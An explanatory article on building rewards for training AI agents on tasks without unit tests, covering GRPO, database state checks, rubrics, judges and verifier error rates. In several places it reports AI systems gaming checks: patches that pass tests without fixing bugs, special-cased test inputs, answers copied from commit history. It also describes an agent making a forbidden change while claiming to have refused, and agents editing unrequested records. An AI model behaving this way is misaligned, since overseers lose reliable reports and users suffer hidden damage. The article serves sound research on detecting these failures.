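# Rewarding AI agents where no unit tests exist: state checks, rubrics, judges and partial credit

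## Why many agent tasks have no unit test

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it attempt a task, scoring the attempt, and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI developers use it to turn language models into agents, which carry out work over many steps by running commands, clicking through software, searching the web and editing files. In programming, developers can take the score from a test suite, a set of small programs that run the new code and check whether it behaves as it should. Tasks such as issuing a refund, making a slide deck or writing a market study have no such tests, so developers who want to train agents on them must first build another way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

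### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. The policy attempts each task several times, and the attempts differ because a language model's output is partly random. Each attempt produces a *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's inputs and actions, including tool results and the final answer. A *verifier*, which can be a program, another language model or a person, then scores the attempt. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software then adjusts the policy's weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) to make the steps of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely.

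"Better" needs a point of comparison. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the score and compares each attempt with the prediction. That second model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it costly to run. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced it with a plain average. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), collects a group of attempts at the same task and gives attempt *i*, with score Rᵢ, an *advantage*:

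Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

A positive advantage makes the steps of that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of roughly +2.6 and each failure roughly −0.4. With four successes in eight, the advantages are +1 and −1, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias that some researchers remove by not dividing by the standard deviation, though this gives less weight to hard tasks with few successes.

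If all eight attempts get the same score, every Rᵢ equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the scores. For a policy that succeeds with probability p on each of G independent attempts, the chance of a group with equal scores is p^G + (1−p)^G. With eight attempts, that is 43% at a 10% success rate and 85% at a 2% success rate. Real task sets produce more of these groups than their average success rate suggests, because they mix tasks the policy always solves with tasks it never solves. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 groups of four attempts, logged while training a small model on school mathematics. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, about 32% of the groups would have been expected to have equal scores. The actual share was 69%, and in most of those groups every attempt failed.

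Long agent tasks increase the waste. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model solved 10.7% of 3,200 software tasks on a single attempt. A stronger model's attempts at such tasks averaged 83.7 turns, so a group of eight failures can take well over 600 turns and provide no training signal. *T1* (2026), which trains agents for command-line work, likewise found that groups usually had no score differences on hard tasks, and used PPO instead.

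Another remedy is to keep sampling. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discard groups of attempts that all succeed or all fail, and draw new groups until the batch is full. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) calculate that a task with a 10% success rate needs about ten attempts on average to produce both a success and a failure. A third remedy is partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for meeting some of a task's requirements, which can separate attempts that would otherwise tie at zero.

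A second weakness, which more attempts do not fix, is that GRPO applies the same advantage to every word the agent wrote. *ProCAP* (2026) points out that this rewards harmful steps in successful attempts and penalizes useful steps in failed ones. The problem comes from using an *outcome reward*, which scores only whether the agent reached the goal. A *process reward* scores how well the agent carried out the work, but it requires some way to judge the steps.

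### What a test suite supplies, and where it fails

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports in open-source projects, uses tests to grade repairs in the usual way. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests for each task. The first set contains tests that failed before the repair and must now pass. The second contains tests that already passed and must still pass, to catch repairs that break something else.

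Such a suite takes little compute to run and needs no human during scoring. It is also repeatable, since the same code normally gets the same result. Because it tests behaviour, two programmers who fix a bug in quite different ways can both get full marks. This tolerance for different solutions is the hardest of these properties to reproduce outside programming.

Rewards of this kind can also be gamed, though *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, notes that developers have widely assumed this is hard. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. One model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and a stronger one on 57.8%. Rajan also examined 873 trajectories that had passed their tests, taken from a public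 training set, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes. One of these contained a special case for the exact input that the test used.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit in which at least 59.4% of the problems examined had this flaw. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower. An agent can also skip the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions models that copied the answer from a project's commit history. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means raising the score used in training (the *proxy reward*) without raising the quality it is meant to measure.

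When a programming test is in doubt, an auditor can usually run the suspect patch and a known good fix on the same inputs and see where the two differ. Rajan established most of these results this way, but there is no equivalent experiment for an explanatory email.

### What developers want to train on now

Mathematics and programming came first because they were easy to score, but demand has since shifted to other kinds of work. In a post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people at start-ups that sell training environments, at newer labs and at leading AI companies. (An environment is the software in which the agent acts, such as a copy of a shop's website, and the actions the agent can take there.) The interviewees saw strong growth in enterprise workflows, such as filing an expense report, updating a customer record, building a pivot table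 or making slides from a brief.

The people interviewed consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a good task, and one founder said that achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Most quoted a price between $200 and $2,000 per task, with $20,000 as a rare extreme for complex software engineering. Mechanize, a company in this business, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task during training. If that is right, training on a badly scored task can cost more than the task itself, so a cheap verifier is a poor way to save money. The sample is small, and many of those interviewed sell environments and so have an interest in saying that quality is worth paying for, although the cost comparison does not depend on their motives.

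Their rules for difficulty follow from the GRPO formula. Several wanted the policy to succeed at a task at least 2 to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might retire a task once the policy passes it about 70% of the time.

### Four kinds of work without a test

When an agent works through a screen, it sees an image or a text outline of the page, but whether it succeeded depends on data stored in a database behind the page. The page can show a "saved" banner when the record hasn't changed, and it may not show changes that were made, whether correct or unwanted. The agent can also reach the same order through the search box, the customer's profile or a link in an old message, so a verifier that compared its clicks with a recorded demonstration would reject most valid routes. A state verifier, a program that reads the stored data after the attempt, avoids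 both problems, but only where the developer can access the data. That often means building a copy of the software. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a website replica and around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product as complex as Slack. One researcher told them that many of the copies in circulation are too buggy to be useful.

In office work, the agent hands over a set of files, called *deliverables*, such as a workbook, a memo that quotes it and slides that summarise the memo. If the agent corrects a revenue figure in the workbook but not in the slides, each file may still look fine when opened alone. A program can compare the two figures, but it can't easily judge whether the memo leads with what the manager needs to know or whether a chart misleads. Comparing the files with a reference answer is of limited help, because two good analysts given the same brief will produce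 different workbooks.

Some research questions have short answers, and training on those is established practice, but the questions need a lot of filtering. Hou and colleagues gathered 75,372 distinct question-and-answer pairs from public sources, then had a model with web access answer each question afresh. They kept a pair only if the new answer agreed with the stored one and current search results supported it, which left 16,855. A commissioned report has no stored answer to compare against. *The Training Grounds*, a blog post that classifies training environments, describes open-ended research as the task type that has no single correct answer and is judged by the quality of the report. Two competent reports can reach opposite recommendations from the same evidence, and a third can reach a sensible recommendation from sources that do not support it.

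**Team tasks.** Suppose one agent plans a market study, three search for material and a fifth writes the report. The whole team gets one score. A searcher who found the right figure shares the penalty if the writer misquotes it, and a searcher who contributed nothing shares the reward if the report is good. Even a perfect test of the finished report wouldn't show which agents deserved credit. GRPO has the same flaw within a single trajectory.

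### A running example: one refund

A small office task has most of these difficulties. A customer's kettle arrived broken. The agent must refund order 1042 ($48) in the shop's system, log the refund in a spreadsheet, and email the customer an explanation. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's blog post, uses a similar retail case, in which the verifier compares the final database with the expected one and also checks policy and communication.

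| Requirement | What can decide it |
|---|---|
| Order 1042 shows exactly one refund, of $48 | A program that reads the shop's database |
| No other order or customer record has changed | A program that compares the database before and after |
| The spreadsheet has one new row with the right order number, date and amount | A program that opens the file |
| The email went to the right address | A program that reads the outbox |
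| The email gives the same amount as the refund | A program in simple cases, otherwise a reader |
| The email gives the true reason and promises nothing the shop does not offer | A reader who has the order record and the shop's policy |
| The email is clear and courteous | A reader |
| The agent checked the refund policy before it paid | A program or reader that goes through the trajectory |

Researchers call a task *semi-verifiable* when a program can check some of its requirements but others need judgment. A person can assess those other requirements, or a *judge* can, meaning a language model used as a verifier. Developers often write the judged requirements as a rubric, a list of weighted criteria.

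The two sorts of check are less separate than they look in the table. A program can search the email for "$48", but it will miss "48 dollars", and it will accept a message that offers a $48 voucher on top of the refund. If the reward is the sum of equally weighted rows, an agent that writes a good email but never issues the refund still collects several points. GRPO will reinforce this behaviour if the other attempts in the group scored even lower. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes one safeguard, which is to give no rubric credit until the checks on the data have passed.

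### Measuring a verifier

A verifier can make two mistakes. A *false positive* marks a failed attempt as a success, and a *false negative* marks a successful attempt as a failure. To count them, someone has to establish by slower and more careful means what really happened. Take 200 attempts at the refund task, with invented figures:

| | Attempt succeeded | Attempt failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
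| Verifier marks success | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Verifier marks failure | 8 | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of failed attempts that the verifier passes (18 of 120, or 15%). The *false negative rate* is the share of successful attempts that it rejects (8 of 80, or 10%). *Precision* is the share of passed attempts that were successful (72 of 90, or 80%). *Recall* is the share of successful attempts that the verifier passes (72 of 80, or 90%). Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.

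Precision depends on how hard the task is as well as on the verifier. If both error rates stay the same but only 20 of the 200 attempts succeed, the verifier passes 18 real successes and 27 failures, and its precision drops to 40%. Most of the attempts that training reinforces are then failures. Developers most want to train on hard tasks, so an error rate that looks tolerable on a balanced sample can be a serious problem in training.

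Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) found in *Rate or Fate?* that when errors are random, whether training works depends largely on 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. This value is 0.75 in the table. The policy learns nothing when it is zero and gets worse when it is negative. Errors that the policy can learn to trigger on purpose are a different and worse case.

Measured error rates vary widely by type of verifier. In the studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93, so they seldom accepted a wrong answer but often rejected a right one in an unexpected format. On the general-science questions in the same comparison, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. A language model that checked answers to a standard set of mathematics problems had a false positive rate of 33.6% and a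 false negative rate of 16.2%. These were all short answers with known solutions, which are easier to check than a refund email.

Where quality is a matter of judgment, there may be no established truth to count against, only the opinions of two raters. Raw agreement between them flatters both. If 95% of attempts fail, a rater who rejects everything without looking will agree with a careful one 95% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

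κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater passes an attempt. In the table of 200 attempts, the raters are the verifier and the careful review, and they agree on 174 attempts, or 87%. The verifier passes 45% and the review passes 40%, so by chance they would both pass an attempt 18% of the time and both fail it 33% of the time, for a total of 51%. Kappa is therefore (0.87 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.73. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

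When Rajan had a second model review the suspect patches, its raw agreement with the first was 79%, but kappa was only 0.58. A third reviewer agreed with the first on 90% of a smaller sample, for a kappa of 0.77. All three reviewers were language models from the same family, so they may share mistakes, which kappa cannot detect.

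## Checking the final state of the software

A state verifier can check several of the requirements in the refund example without relying on the agent's own account of what it did, which can be wrong. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gave agents a task in which a change to a company's IT systems still needed a committee's approval, so the right behaviour was to stop. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but said it had refused. A verifier that relied on the agent's closing message would have recorded those 12 runs as safe refusals. The other model families in the study rarely or never did this, but finding it in one family is a good reason to check the data in the system itself.

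### From a known start to a verdict

The first step is to give every run the same starting data. Khurdi's benchmark, AgentRelBench, loads a fresh copy of the same database before each run, so no run inherits another's changes. GRPO depends on this because if two attempts at the refund shared a database, the agent might find the money already paid when it made the second. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) isolate each attempt for the same reason in ThinkingBox, a simulated business environment they built at Microsoft and several universities.

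The agent then works until it stops or runs out of steps. The environment Khurdi used deletes its database at the end of a run, so AgentRelBench saves a copy of the whole final state first.

Next, a program compares the two copies. It matches rows by primary key (each row's unique identifier) and lists every row that is new, missing or different. The program has to skip fields that change whatever the agent does, such as the time of the last update. To find these fields, Khurdi replayed the same actions on separately loaded copies, and only clock times differed. The list of skipped fields should be short, since the verifier can't detect damage in any field on it.

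Finally, the program tests the changes against the task's requirements. Li and colleagues write the result as a product:

V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ

Each cᵢ is 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single unmet condition reduces the whole reward to zero.

Crashes need a separate rule, because scoring a run zero when a server times out halfway through the refund penalizes the policy for something it didn't do. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that simulates 35 services such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. The benchmark reruns attempts that end because of a temporary infrastructure fault and never scores them, but it counts refusals, malformed output and exhausted budgets as failures. Khurdi makes one exception for crashed runs, which is that a run still counts as damaging if the agent did damage before the crash.

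### The check for the refund

A state verifier for the refund could look like this in simplified Python. The attempt fails if the condition on any `assert` line is false. The saved copies include the shop's database, the spreadsheet and the outbox.

```python
def check_refund(before, after):
    changes = diff(before, after, ignore=["updated_at"])

    # What must have happened
    refunds = changes.added("refunds")
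    assert len(refunds) == 1
    assert refunds[0].order_id == 1042
    assert refunds[0].amount_cents == 4800
    assert after.order(1042).payment_status == "refunded"

    log = changes.added("refund_log")          # the spreadsheet
    assert len(log) == 1
    assert log[0].order_id == 1042
    assert to_cents(log[0].amount) == 4800
    assert to_date(log[0].date) == after.today

    emails = changes.added("outbox")
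    assert len(emails) == 1
    assert emails[0].to == before.order(1042).customer_email

    # What must not have happened
    changes.remove(refunds[0], log[0], emails[0])
    changes.remove_field("orders", 1042, "payment_status")
    assert changes.is_empty()
```

The last block sets aside the expected changes and fails the attempt if any others remain, for example if the agent also cancelled another customer's order, edited an address or deleted a row. The code takes the customer's email address from the copy saved before the run, so an agent can't pass by sending the message to the wrong address and then changing the record to match. The code doesn't check what the email says, so a reader has to.

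The last line is also the most likely to reject good work. Suppose the shop's software lowers the customer's "total spent" figure whenever it records a refund. Every correct attempt then causes one unexpected change and fails. The developer can find such effects by making the refund correctly once and looking at everything that changed. An agent that adds a note to order 1042 saying that the kettle arrived broken is harder to judge. The code above fails that agent, although many managers would welcome the note.

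### Three designs

Without its last block, the refund check would only assert the values of named fields. Such a check is quick to write and passes any solution that sets those fields correctly, even one that does damage elsewhere in the software's state.

A stricter design compares the complete final state with a reference state. ThinkingBox does this for all 507 of its tasks, which cover retail, travel, insurance and internal staff support. The agent may take its steps in any order and recover from failed calls, but it fails if the final state has a wrong value, a missing row or an extra row, such as a duplicate support ticket. This design requires every task to have exactly one correct end state, so Li and colleagues had to leave out workflows with several defensible outcomes.

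GRPO training with the verdict as the reward raised a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model from 51.7% to 60.8% on the benchmark. This is good evidence that a state verifier can be used to train agents. It is weaker evidence about how the agents treat customers, because nothing checks the final message in 477 of the 507 tasks. In those tasks, an agent that makes the right refund but tells the customer the wrong amount would pass.

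The third design gives the list of changes to a judge. In MultiVerse, a language model receives the request, the agent's database changes, the changes made by a reference solution and a short list of requirements for the final state, and decides whether the differences matter. In one task, a user asks the agent to record a customer's bakery order, and the agent has to ask for the quantities. In one attempt, the agent set the preparation alarm for 03:00 where the reference solution had 03:45, and marked the deposit as pending where the reference had "yes". The judge accepted the result because both alarms left time before the 05:00 delivery and the request didn't mention whether the customer had paid. It rejected another attempt in which the agent guessed one item of each kind, when the correct order was six rolls and 24 croissants.

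Yang and colleagues take the majority of three separate judgments. In an audit of 200 trajectories, these majority verdicts agreed with human reviewers in 97.5% of the checks on database changes, 92% of those on the agent's final message and 100% of those on special instructions. The reviewers could read the judge's verdict and explanation while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

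MultiVerse also runs ordinary assertions, and an attempt must pass both the assertions and the judge, so the judge can't overrule an assertion that wrongly rejects an attempt. But after their experiments, Yang and colleagues used disagreements between the two to find assertions that were too strict, and loosened them. They estimate that the assertions had wrongly rejected 2.1% of attempts before this correction, though the estimate comes from a language model's review of a sample.

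The table gives the verdicts one would expect from each design on four attempts at the refund.

| Attempt | Named fields only | Full comparison | Judge reading the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | Pass | Pass, if the email's wording is exempt | Pass |
| Refund correct, but the agent also cancelled another customer's order | Pass, wrongly | Fail | Fail, if the judge notices |
| Refund correct, with a useful note on order 1042 | Pass | Fail, arguably wrongly | Probably pass |
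| Refund of $84 instead of $48 | Fail | Fail | Fail, if the judge notices |

A developer can combine them, for instance by using exact comparison for money and permissions and a judge for any leftover changes.

### Matching the check to the type of data

An exact comparison works for an order number but not for a paragraph of text, so *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tests the two differently. The benchmark has 420 office tasks, written in Chinese and set in a simulated company. Its verifier replays a stored sequence of reference actions on a fresh copy of the data and compares the result with the agent's. In 104 tasks, the reference actions write free text. For these, the verifier first ignores differences of wording in 24 named text fields and requires everything else to match exactly. A language model then checks the text, accepting different wording but rejecting invented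 facts, a changed purpose, missing text, and messages that don't make clear what they are about.

Liu and colleagues added this step because exact comparison had rejected harmless rewording, and some attempts had passed although their text never reached the database. Checks should also allow for harmless differences in how numbers and dates are written. In the bakery task, MultiVerse's assertions accept a quantity of 6 where the reference has 6.0, and the refund check above converts the logged amount and date before comparing them.

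When a task is only to look something up, the correct final state is the same as the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes the state check. OfficePrism therefore also has a judge decide whether the agent's work supports the expected answer. Across 124 combinations of model and agent software, the median pass rate was 82.6% on the database state check alone and 67.9% when the agent also had to satisfy the judge.

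### Hiding the expected values

The checker has to contain the right values, and an agent that can read them may copy them instead of working them out. The risk is greatest when the checker runs inside the page that the agent is using, as it does in *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 2,910 short tasks on parts of web pages, such as date pickers and filterable tables. *ComponentBench* keeps the target values in private variables of the page's program, so they don't appear in the visible text or the accessibility labels. A script also removes the hidden tags that programmers add to web pages for testing, and a scanner confirms that none remain.

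In one task, the page shows three similar tables called Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter Invoices to late payments in euros and click "Apply". The checker tests both filters and requires that the other two tables remain unfiltered. It counts only the committed state, so choosing the right options without clicking "Apply" fails. The task file also lists nearly correct states that the checker must reject.

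A success banner appears as soon as the state is right. This is convenient for stopping a run, but an agent could try one option after another until the banner appears. A developer who uses such tasks for training could prevent this by checking the state only after the agent declares that it has finished.

On a public benchmark, a model may simply be able to look up the answers. OSWorld, a set of 361 tasks on a virtual Linux computer with internet access, has its expected results online, so a model could in principle download them during a task. Epoch AI raised this possibility in a review of the benchmark but knew of no case of a model doing this.

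### Writing the task and its checker together

If one person writes a request and another later writes its checker, they may disagree about what counts as done. Developers now often have a language model produce both at once. For OfficePrism, the model receives the business rules, the available tools and a sample of the company's records. In a single response, it writes the employee's request, the reference actions and the expected reply. A program runs the reference actions on a copy of the data and discards any task where they fail. A second model call rates the surviving tasks for coherence, realism and difficulty. Human reviewers cut 852 candidates to 574 and repaired some of the expected replies. Liu and colleagues chose the final 420 from these.

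Replay shows only that the reference actions run. If the model's actions don't fulfil the request it wrote, they may still run without error, and the checker will then require the wrong result. Human review is one protection against this. For ComponentBench, one language model wrote the task descriptions and their success conditions, and another built the pages. A person then carried out every task twice, and the team corrected tasks that were broken or no longer matched their descriptions. Another protection is to test the checkers on failed attempts. ThinkingBox's reviewers confirm that each checker rejects an agent that does nothing, as well as wrong, missing and extra changes.

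Agents solved 394 of MultiVerse's 396 public tasks at least once. This makes it unlikely that many of the tasks are impossible, but it doesn't show whether any checker is too easy to satisfy.

### Correct work that checkers reject

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of those verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the attempts, the agent had succeeded but the checker had made an error, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. Two language models reviewed every attempt, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the attempts, including every one on which the models disagreed.

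| Benchmark | What its checker reads | Failures audited | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Records in the business software ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| VisualWebArena | Answers, web addresses, page contents and images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| OSWorld | Files and application data on a virtual computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
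| AssistantBench | The agent's answer, against a stored answer | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

WebArena's checker rejected an agent's correct list of five book recommendations because the wording didn't match. OSWorld's checkers rejected valid alternative solutions, and one of its tasks required the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery data. AssistantBench runs agents on the live web, where they encountered broken search engines and CAPTCHAs.

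WorkArena's clean result fits the pattern and suggests that checkers should read structured records wherever they can, but with only 24 attempts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%. The share of wrong verdicts also depended on the rater, ranging from 7.7% to 20.2% on the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, although this set deliberately included the hardest cases.

Dong and colleagues sampled only rejected attempts, so they couldn't measure false positives. Their 15.3% is a share of the rejected attempts, not of the successful ones, so it isn't a false negative rate. In the invented table of 200 attempts, the comparable figure would be 8 of the 110 rejected attempts, or 7%.

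A second audit comes closer to measuring the false negative rate. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a smaller version of WebArena, in four settings, and had people review every attempt that the automatic evaluator marked as a failure. The evaluator had missed 9 to 14 successes per setting, which lowered the measured success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. These made up 15.5% to 24.6% of all the successes that the evaluator and reviewers found. If every attempt that the evaluator passed was a real success, that range is the false negative rate. Strict formatting rules caused many of the errors. In other cases, the evaluator overlooked a correct change, or the agent reached a valid result but ended with a stop or answer action that the evaluator didn't accept.

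These errors can change the conclusion of an experiment. With one type of memory aid, GPT-5.5 appeared to do worse when it was allowed more steps, passing 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and 43 with a limit of 25. After human correction the counts were 58 and 57, so most of the apparent decline came from the evaluator.

Epoch AI instead reviewed OSWorld by reading the tasks themselves, which can also reveal checkers that are too lax. One reviewer inspected every task and a second rechecked a random sample. They judged that about 10% had serious errors. One task asks for hire cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its checker also requires pick-up and return at 12 noon, which the request never mentions. Another asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet shown at 260%. Its checker tests only whether the zoom level has fallen, so an agent trained on this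 task would earn the same reward for shrinking the sheet to an unreadable 10% as for zooming out slightly.

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks also rely on live web data. The checker for a hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible. The developers repair the benchmark, but this makes scores from different dates hard to compare. They revised most of the tasks in July 2025, and by the time of the review had changed the instructions of roughly another 10%.

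### Damage outside the checked fields

A false positive is usually more harmful in training than a false negative, because the reward then reinforces the damage. Khurdi measured how often this could happen by running AgentRelBench on top of EnterpriseOps-Gym, a set of simulated business systems whose verifiers are database queries written for each task. For the main task, the one with the missing approval, these queries test whether the agent reopened an incident and whether the planned change's status is still "implement".

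Three models that Khurdi had kept out of the benchmark's development did damage in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of them, the agent did not change the status but edited something else, such as the description, the implementation plan or a work note. The built-in verifier scored all 18 as successes. The released data contains 58 damaging runs of the task in total. The verifier passed all 21 that left the status unchanged and failed all 37 that changed it.

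The figure of 18 in 20 shouldn't be read as a typical miss rate. The rate was 19 in 39 across all seven models whose results on this task the paper reports, and Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be common. It's also debatable whether an unrequested work note counts as damage, since AgentRelBench determines this from a list of permitted changes that Khurdi wrote for each task. But the built-in verifier would have missed a serious edit to those fields just as easily. Comparing the whole database also doesn't settle how large a penalty should be. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 cases unrelated to its task, and AgentRelBench still rated the severity as low because its scale is based on the type of action, not the number of records.

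Damage also varied from run to run, and no model did damage on every attempt at any task. For the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage during development, on average 80% of runs did none. A developer who tests a new verifier on one or two attempts per task will therefore often miss the side effects that the verifier fails to catch.

### Legal alternatives and near misses

Developers can find out whether a checker is too strict or too lax by testing it on final states whose correct verdict they already know. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a collection of such states from 97 tasks in copies of Linear (an issue tracker), Slack, Box (a file store) and a calendar. Some are legal alternatives, which differ from the usual solution in ways the request allows. Others are near misses, made by breaking one requirement in a successful final state.

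Ning and colleagues compared checker programs written by two DeepSeek models with the same models acting as agentic judges, which could query the software before deciding on each attempt. One test used 99 failed and 36 successful final states from tasks that involve collections of items. The programs written by the smaller model, DeepSeek Flash, wrongly accepted 3.5% of the failures, compared with 31.7% for the judge. But they accepted only 77.8% of the valid results, compared with 98.6% for the judge.

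Rad, Filom and colleagues proposed a measure equal to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. On this measure, the programs score 0.74 and the judge 0.67. The judge did better on a broader sample of final states that agents had reached on their own. The average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures rejected was 99.0% for the judge and 92.1% for the programs. The programs were much faster, with a median of 0.58 seconds per check against the judge's 20.69, which matters when training requires many thousands of checks.

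Some of the programs failed because the model had written one particular answer into the code. In one task, the agent had to assign a garden plot to a new person without changing the plot's status. The status was "Active" in the data the model used to write the checker, and one program tested for the word "Active" instead of comparing the status before and after. When Ning and colleagues changed the starting status to "Dormant", the program rejected agents that had correctly preserved it and accepted a result in which it had changed to "Active". After such changes to the starting data, 82 of the 96 programs by DeepSeek Flash and 79 of the 96 by the larger DeepSeek Pro still classified every final state correctly. Developers who vary the starting data to get more training tasks out of one checker can expect such errors.

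Other programs accepted results that were slightly wrong. In a file-sorting task, one program looked for the relevant records at the wrong level inside a file, so it counted eight qualifying files instead of nine and accepted a result that left out the ninth.

Ning and colleagues also used some of the programs to decide when an agent could stop working. They paired each of 44 agent runs with a program and restarted every run from two points. The agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of the 33 cases where the program had made no errors on the test states, and in 1 of the 11 where it had. In one of those 11 cases, the agent had correctly assigned some issues to the current "Backend" team, but the program rejected the result because it still checked for the team that had previously held that name. Told only that its work was not accepted, the agent moved two issues to the old team,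 and the program then passed the incorrect result. This experiment involved no training, but a reward from the same program would push a policy toward the same incorrect result.

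## Rubrics as rewards

For the parts of the refund email that must be read to be assessed, a developer can have a judge decide whether the email meets each criterion in a rubric. The developer then uses the criteria's weights to combine the judge's yes-or-no answers into a number for training.

### From criteria to a number

Suppose the rubric for the customer's email lists three things the email should do and one it must not do. Two emails give the true reason and are polite, but leave out the amount. One of them also promises a free gift that the shop doesn't offer.

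| Criterion | Weight | Email with the false promise | Email without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true reason for the refund | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| States the amount, $48 | +3 | No | No |
| Is clear and courteous | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Promises something the shop doesn't offer | −4 | Yes | No |
| Points | | 3 | 7 |
| Reward | | 7/14 = 0.50 | 11/14 = 0.79 |

The last row comes from this formula:

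R = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ − N) / (P − N)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and bᵢ is 1 if the criterion is true of the email and 0 if it isn't. P is the sum of the positive weights (10) and N is the sum of the negative ones (−4). The worst possible email gets 0 and the best gets 1. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, uses this scale to compare models on particular categories of criteria. A developer would get the same rewards by changing the last criterion to "promises nothing the shop doesn't offer" and giving it a weight of +4.

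Another common formula divides the points by P alone, which gives the two emails 0.30 and 0.70. Scores can then fall below zero, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) notes. The scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises negative scores to zero.

In GRPO, the choice between the two formulas often makes no difference, because attempts at the same task get the same advantages either way. Raising negative scores to zero does make a difference, because an email that contains only the false promise would then score the same as a blank one, and training would not favor the blank one. The scale also matters if the developer skips the division by the standard deviation or adds the rubric score to another reward.

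### From general preferences to criteria for each request

Before rubrics, developers usually scored open-ended answers with a learned reward model. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to predict which one they would prefer. It gives each answer a single number with no reasons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models need many comparisons and tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting.

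*Constitutional AI* (2022) made part of the standard explicit by replacing people's labels of harmful answers with a short list of written principles, which a language model applies. The same list applies to every request, so it can't include anything that matters only in one case.

For OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation. In one example that *OPD Before RL* reproduces, a user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer earns nine points for direct advice on relieving the strain and improving posture. It loses five for not telling the user to seek professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse. A judge given only a general principle about being helpful would be unlikely to look for that warning. *RubricRAG* (2026) compared human-written rubrics with different levels of detail and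 found that those written for the individual question were the most accurate at picking the better of two answers.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic judgments, which give one overall verdict, from analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately, and atomic rubrics, which consist only of yes-or-no questions. The email rubric above is atomic, as are most rubrics that developers use as rewards.

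### Training on medical and scientific questions

HealthBench was built for testing models, but Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used the same kind of rubric for training. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, each given the reference answers. The models were told to write 7 to 20 criteria per question and averaged 7.5.

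One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full dose of 780 milliequivalents but recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. The rubric marks the formula and the recommended dose as essential, the reason for a partial dose as important, and an explanation of the patient's test result as optional.

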